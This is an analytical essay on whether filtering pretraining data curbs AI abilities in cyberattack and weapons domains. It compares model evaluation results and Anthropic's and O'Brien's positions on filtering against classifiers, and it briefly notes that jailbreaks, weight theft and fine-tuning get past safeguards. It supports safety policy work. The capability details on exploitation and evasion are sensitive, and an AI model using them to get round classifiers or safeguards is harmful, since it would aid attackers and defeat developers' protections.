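In September 2026 OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

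Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in a browser component, but it might have read about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have memorised those two, although it may have read about similar ones.

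An outside test suggests more limited abilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real, current systems with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's designation, though OpenAI also relied on assessments led by experts, who may have chosen different targets or drawn better performance from the model.

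Astra also improved much less at avoiding detection than at finding and exploiting flaws. On Irregular's evasion tasks it scored 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor. Evasion may be harder to learn by trial and error because an intruder often can't tell whether anyone has noticed.

### Models without targeted security training

None of these models is known to have been trained without security text. The results reflect security knowledge and general skill together, so they can't show how much of this ability filtering out that text would have prevented.

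Anthropic provides the nearest thing to a comparison. It describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and Quartz (2026) reports that it also withheld such training from Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table compares both with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work at the time, with safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
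| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Trials that turned known browser crashes into working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many targets as Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects general improvement, which is plausible because finding a flaw is similar to the debugging every programmer does. However, Opus 5's training text runs to May 2026 and may include published accounts of some of the flaws used in the test.

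Opus 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into exploits, though the two were comparable on many tests of general ability. Exploitation may therefore depend more on specialised knowledge or practice, and a filter might have more effect there. But Anthropic doesn't explain how Mythos 5's training differed, and its lead may have another cause. The gap was small on AISI's ranges. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks.

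Withholding targeted training is also much milder than filtering. Anthropic used classifiers to clean Opus 5's training data, but doesn't say that it removed security writing. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, during training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that model was about as good at cybersecurity as its predecessor but more capable overall. The efforts may have cancelled out the cybersecurity gains that general improvement would otherwise have brought. Outsiders don't know the method, so they can't tell what this implies for filtering.

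### What has to be found on the spot

A model can't work out from general programming skill how a particular organisation has set up its network, which old machines it still runs, or what passwords its staff use. A randomly chosen password has no pattern to reason from. Some equipment also has no public documentation, especially in factories and power stations.

Filtering the training text hardly affects these facts, because most of them were never in it. An intruder learns them by observing the target system. Irregular reports, for example, that Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by examining its system components and testing how they behaved. The model still needs general knowledge to decide where to look and to interpret what it finds. Zero Energy also had a layout that no training document could have described, and the models explored it themselves.

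Access to the target therefore matters more than documents about it. The owner can control access by disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, watching for intruders and fixing flaws quickly. These measures work equally well whether a model recalls an attack or invents it. They don't protect widely sold software in the same way, because an attacker can buy or download a copy and study it privately.

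### Whether filtering would slow weaker models

Removing security text might still hold back models that are too weak to work out the methods themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model that also had no targeted security training, completed 3.3% of the multi-stage attacks in the table and produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Anthropic thinks this model's security skills also probably emerged from general ability. If weak models depend more on recipes they have read, filtering could remove much of their limited security ability.

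Most filtering experiments don't test this. Rathi and Radford review earlier work on removing whole documents, but that work concerns chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. The closest experiment in cybersecurity is in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues divided their training text into a core (web pages, general scientific papers and ordinary code) and four specialised collections, one of which held cybersecurity papers. They trained models on the core alone, or on the core plus one collection, and compared them with models trained on everything.

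The models trained without a collection were worse at predicting text from it, and this gap widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap stayed small on text the filter had left in. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern for medicine. These results suggest that general code doesn't make up for missing security papers, at least in small models.

The experiment measured how well models predicted academic papers, though, and a model can be bad at that and still good at finding mistakes in a program. The web pages in the core presumably also contained some security writing. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare two capable models that are identical except that one was trained without security writing. Both would examine and run unfamiliar programs.

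If filtering does slow models down, AISI's doubling times can be used to estimate the delay. If a filter halved the length of the security tasks a model can complete, later models would need 4.7 months to make up the loss at the February rate. AISI found that open-weight models, where filtering matters most, trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, so such a filter would roughly double that gap. System owners could use the extra time to fix flaws.

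But defenders, many of whom use the same skills as attackers, would also lose the filtered model's help. Roland and colleagues partly address this with a method in which specialised text mainly trains separate modules. A company can switch these modules off for most users and leave them on for trusted ones. With the modules off, the models predicted the specialised text about as badly as filtered models did. The method suits a company that runs its own model, but anyone who releases the weights would have to leave out the security module, which would withhold it from defenders too.

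## Nuclear physics, chemistry, biology and cybersecurity compared

The four fields differ in how much a model can derive and how easily it can check its guesses, so a filter that works for one may do little for another. The table compares the fields and gives the main basis for each entry in brackets: experiments, the history of past programmes, or argument alone.

| Field | What follows from theory | Contingent facts | Cheap verifier | Skill and materials needed | How broad an effective filter must be |
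|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Much of a basic design (history) | Measured data, much of it published, and test results (history) | None for a whole weapon (history) | Very high, because of the nuclear material (history) | Narrow for records of real designs, very broad for the physics (argument) |
| Chemistry | Which reactions are plausible, but often not how well they work (experiment) | Yields and many properties (experiment) | For single properties, but not for a whole process (argument) | Considerable, though lower than for nuclear weapons (history) | Probably broad, because industry and medicine use the same chemistry (argument) |
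| Biology | Little of the detail (experiment) | Most of the detail (experiment) | Rarely (experiment) | High for novices, but falling (experiment) | Disputed (experiments on small models, and unpublished tests) |
| Cybersecurity | Much, once the model has the program (experiment) | The target's layout, settings and passwords (argument) | Running a copy of the program (experiment) | A computer and access to the target (experiment) | Very broad, because ordinary code teaches much of it (argument) |

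The last column has the weakest support. Researchers have mostly tested filters on biology and medicine, so the other three entries are inferences from how much each field shares with harmless work.

### Why the rows differ

The nuclear row relies heavily on the Nth Country Experiment, which had only one team. A filter probably matters least here, since a newcomer with a good design would still need the nuclear material. Companies may also struggle to know which passages to remove, and would then have to guess or remove more than necessary. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, says the company leaves testing for nuclear risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. To protect secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance.

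Chemistry has the least evidence of the four fields. Anthropic did not run its own chemical tests on Opus 4 and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical weapons together with text about other weapons and reported one combined score. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that filtered chemistry alone. The entries on theory and contingent facts are based on how well computers predict ordinary reactions and properties, and hazardous chemistry may be easier or harder to predict. The entry on skill is based largely on one group, Aum Shinrikyo.

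Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 show how much it helps to be able to check which answers are right. One set of questions, written by SecureBio, asked how to engineer harmless organisms in unusual ways. Opus 4 scored 0.45 out of 1 on average, and 0.81 when the testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. But in its cybersecurity tests, the company counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, since the attacker would see which one worked.

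Both scoring rules are simplifications. A biologist with a laboratory can check some answers, though slowly, and an intruder on a live network may be noticed before making 30 attempts. But the gap between 0.45 and 0.81 roughly shows how much of a model's ability a user can't exploit without a way to check its answers. A quick automated test for the same biological questions would nearly double the model's useful score without any change to its training data.

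Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on skill matters in biology. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some suspected that people overstate how much of a barrier it is. The company paid for longer studies. The table's entry on skill is based on trials in which novices used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company judged filtering training data a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that the missing knowledge would remain a safeguard even if a model were jailbroken or its weights were stolen. But removing only the information directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved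 those results, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. This would have made the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure the reduction in risk justified that loss.

He also expected filtering to work less well as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried to filter that kind of data, but this did not give enough assurance. It preferred its "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that screen questions and answers, which it can update when somebody finds a way past them.

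Wei thought filtering might still suit papers on controlling AI systems, or other areas where the dangerous information has few good uses. Chen and colleagues had suggested something similar for papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work.

Wei's account sounds more pessimistic than the results that Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published in August 2025. They had removed a third of a model's margin over chance on hazardous questions without significantly damaging its performance elsewhere. The two are compatible because two-thirds of the margin remained, which matters to a company deciding whether a model is safe to release. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether he was describing the same experiments or later ones.

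Other research partly supports him. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing an entire scientific or engineering domain can give durable protection, while removing a niche topic does not. If that holds for larger models, a developer has to choose between a narrow filter that gives little lasting protection and a broad one that removes useful science.

### O'Brien's reply

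Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage filter, and how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with the loss of closely related harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the company had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

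One of his questions was what replaced the deleted documents. If a developer deletes biology papers and fills the space with ordinary web pages, the model trains on less biology and gets worse at it. O'Brien's team filled the space with extra general biology instead, and he reported that this prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not do the same, it may have overestimated the damage from filtering. But extra textbook biology can't replace specialist findings that appear only in the deleted papers.

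O'Brien also wanted to know what kind of test Anthropic had used. His team's filter had brought a model's score on the biology proxy close to chance while barely lowering its score on college-level biology questions. He took this to suggest that a model can lose dangerous abilities and keep a college-level understanding of biology, though he acknowledged the limits of multiple-choice tests. Working scientists need much more than college-level biology, so these tests reveal little about how much filtering would hinder research.

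The tests are also a poor guide to practical danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that one benchmark was built to help researchers develop unlearning methods and was not optimised for measuring practical laboratory knowledge. This description fits WMDP, which both O'Brien's team and Chen's used. Epoch also finds that models score almost perfectly on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. Wei's and O'Brien's conclusions could therefore both be right if Anthropic looked at what its models could do with tools and O'Brien's team looked at what small models could recall.

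Another participant in the discussion argued that filtering is redundant even if it works perfectly. A model with a search tool can still find the dangerous information, so the developer has to either train the model not to use it or monitor what the model does. If those safeguards work, the developer doesn't need the filter.

This argument is strong if the other safeguards are reliable, but Anthropic admits that no classifier is perfect. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and half of the missed requests need knowledge that the filter removed, then only one dangerous request in 200 gets a useful answer. The filter helps less if the people who can defeat the classifier are also good at finding the missing documents, which seems likely for at least some of them.

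### Separate models for most users and for specialists

O'Brien suggested a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer would train one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other version further on the documents that had been filtered out and offer it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists.

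The proposal assumes that few people need the sensitive material, that the developer can identify them, and that the specialist version can learn the subject well after first being trained without it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues retrained on biology papers did not catch up with the unfiltered one. This suggests that filtering can hinder an attacker who retrains the model, but it might also hinder a developer who wants a specialist version. A developer could do far more training than that, but nobody seems to have tested how well the specialist version would perform. The modular models of Roland and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the specialist material from the start.

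Anthropic already distinguishes between users and between requests without filtering. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), on the safeguards for Opus 4, describes exempting vetted organisations from some classifier actions. For a later model, Claude Fable 5, biology requests that trigger the classifier go to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained this classifier after launch to interrupt far fewer harmless requests. The retrained classifier still stops some research that has both good and harmful uses.

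Classifiers therefore also hinder legitimate science, but the company can reduce this problem without retraining the main model. A mistake in a pretraining filter is harder to correct, because the developer has to teach the model what it missed or start again. But a jailbreak or theft of the weights would expose much less in O'Brien's general version.

### Whether Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4

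A participant in the same discussion claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons-related text from Opus 4's training data. By this account, the company hoped to bring the model below the threshold for stricter safeguards, but could not show that it had succeeded. If so, this would be a rare test of filtering on a large commercial model.

Anthropic's documents confirm only the last part. The system card's account of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including "deduplication and classification". A classifier might have removed weapons-related text, but it might equally have removed spam. The report on Opus 4's safeguards lists classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and access controls as deployment measures, but not pretraining filtering. Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiment three months after Opus 4 came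 out. They described it as a test on medium-sized models and didn't link it to Opus 4.

A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company must apply the stricter safeguards unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. A model can therefore require these safeguards without having crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not decided whether Opus 4 had crossed it.

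One reason for the uncertainty was a small trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attacker. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%, which is about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times a significant additional risk. Each average had a stated error of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere between

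> 50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3 and 76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3

at the extremes. Every participant's plan also had critical failures.

Even if Anthropic did filter the data, these results wouldn't show the filter's effect, because the company did not publish results for an unfiltered copy of Opus 4. Participants could also use the model's research tools, which might have found whatever the filter had removed. In a separate test of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, although it did better on many other biological tasks. Either a filter or chance could produce that pattern, and Anthropic considered the test's grading unreliable.

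### What remains unmeasured

Casper and colleagues list several unknowns that researchers would need to measure to settle the dispute. One is how much harmless text, and of what quality, models of different sizes would need in order to learn dangerous abilities, if they can learn them this way at all. Others are whether filtering one field damages a model's abilities in another, and how well filtering works where useful and dangerous abilities are closely linked, as in cybersecurity.

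It is also unclear how much time, money and effort an attacker would need. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they are unsure whether collecting good documents is a serious obstacle. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests done before its release.

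O'Brien wanted to study how filtering changes as models grow, but lacked the computing power. A participant in the discussion estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. At that price researchers can afford to train pairs of small models, but the dispute is about models that cost far more. Anthropic may already have some of the answers, and O'Brien urged the company to publish any experiments it has run on the question.

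### Choosing safeguards for closed models

A developer can filter out only the hazardous details, or also filter out the science from which a model could derive them. Or it can leave both in and rely on other safeguards.

A closed model has to rely mostly on other safeguards. Anthropic designed its classifiers for Opus 4 to prevent long, repeated help with a complicated process, not to withhold single facts that are commonly available. A filter on facts, by contrast, can remove a detail that the model would otherwise have recalled, but it leaves the model generally able to guide someone through a long project.

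Filtering facts still seems worthwhile as an additional safeguard, at least in biology, if the developer can keep the filter narrow. It takes little computing and would limit what a thief gains by stealing the weights. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens sacrifices less useful knowledge than removing whole documents for the same reduction in unwanted ability, so better filters may reduce this loss further.

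Filtering out scientific premises is much harder to justify for a closed model. Every user would lose the science, whereas a classifier can block its dangerous uses and allow the rest. Each more capable model could also require removing more science.

### Choosing safeguards for open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can remove its classifiers and refusals, so filtering facts out of the training data is one of the few safeguards left. Filtering should work best in biology, where theory supplies little of the detail, and worst in cybersecurity, where the model can test its own guesses. Casper and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous documents that a user puts in the prompt. Some unlearning methods prevent this, but nobody has yet found one whose protection survives fine-tuning.

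The case for filtering premises is stronger here because the developer has fewer alternatives. A company could, for example, release an open model without advanced virology and keep a model with that knowledge on its own servers for vetted scientists, much as O'Brien proposed. This would mainly disadvantage scientists who can't send their data to a company or whose institutions fail its checks. In cybersecurity, filtering premises would remove so much programming that few people would want the model.

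If no acceptable filter makes a model safe enough, the developer can delay the release or withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on releasing models in stages, where a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its safeguards. This gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.
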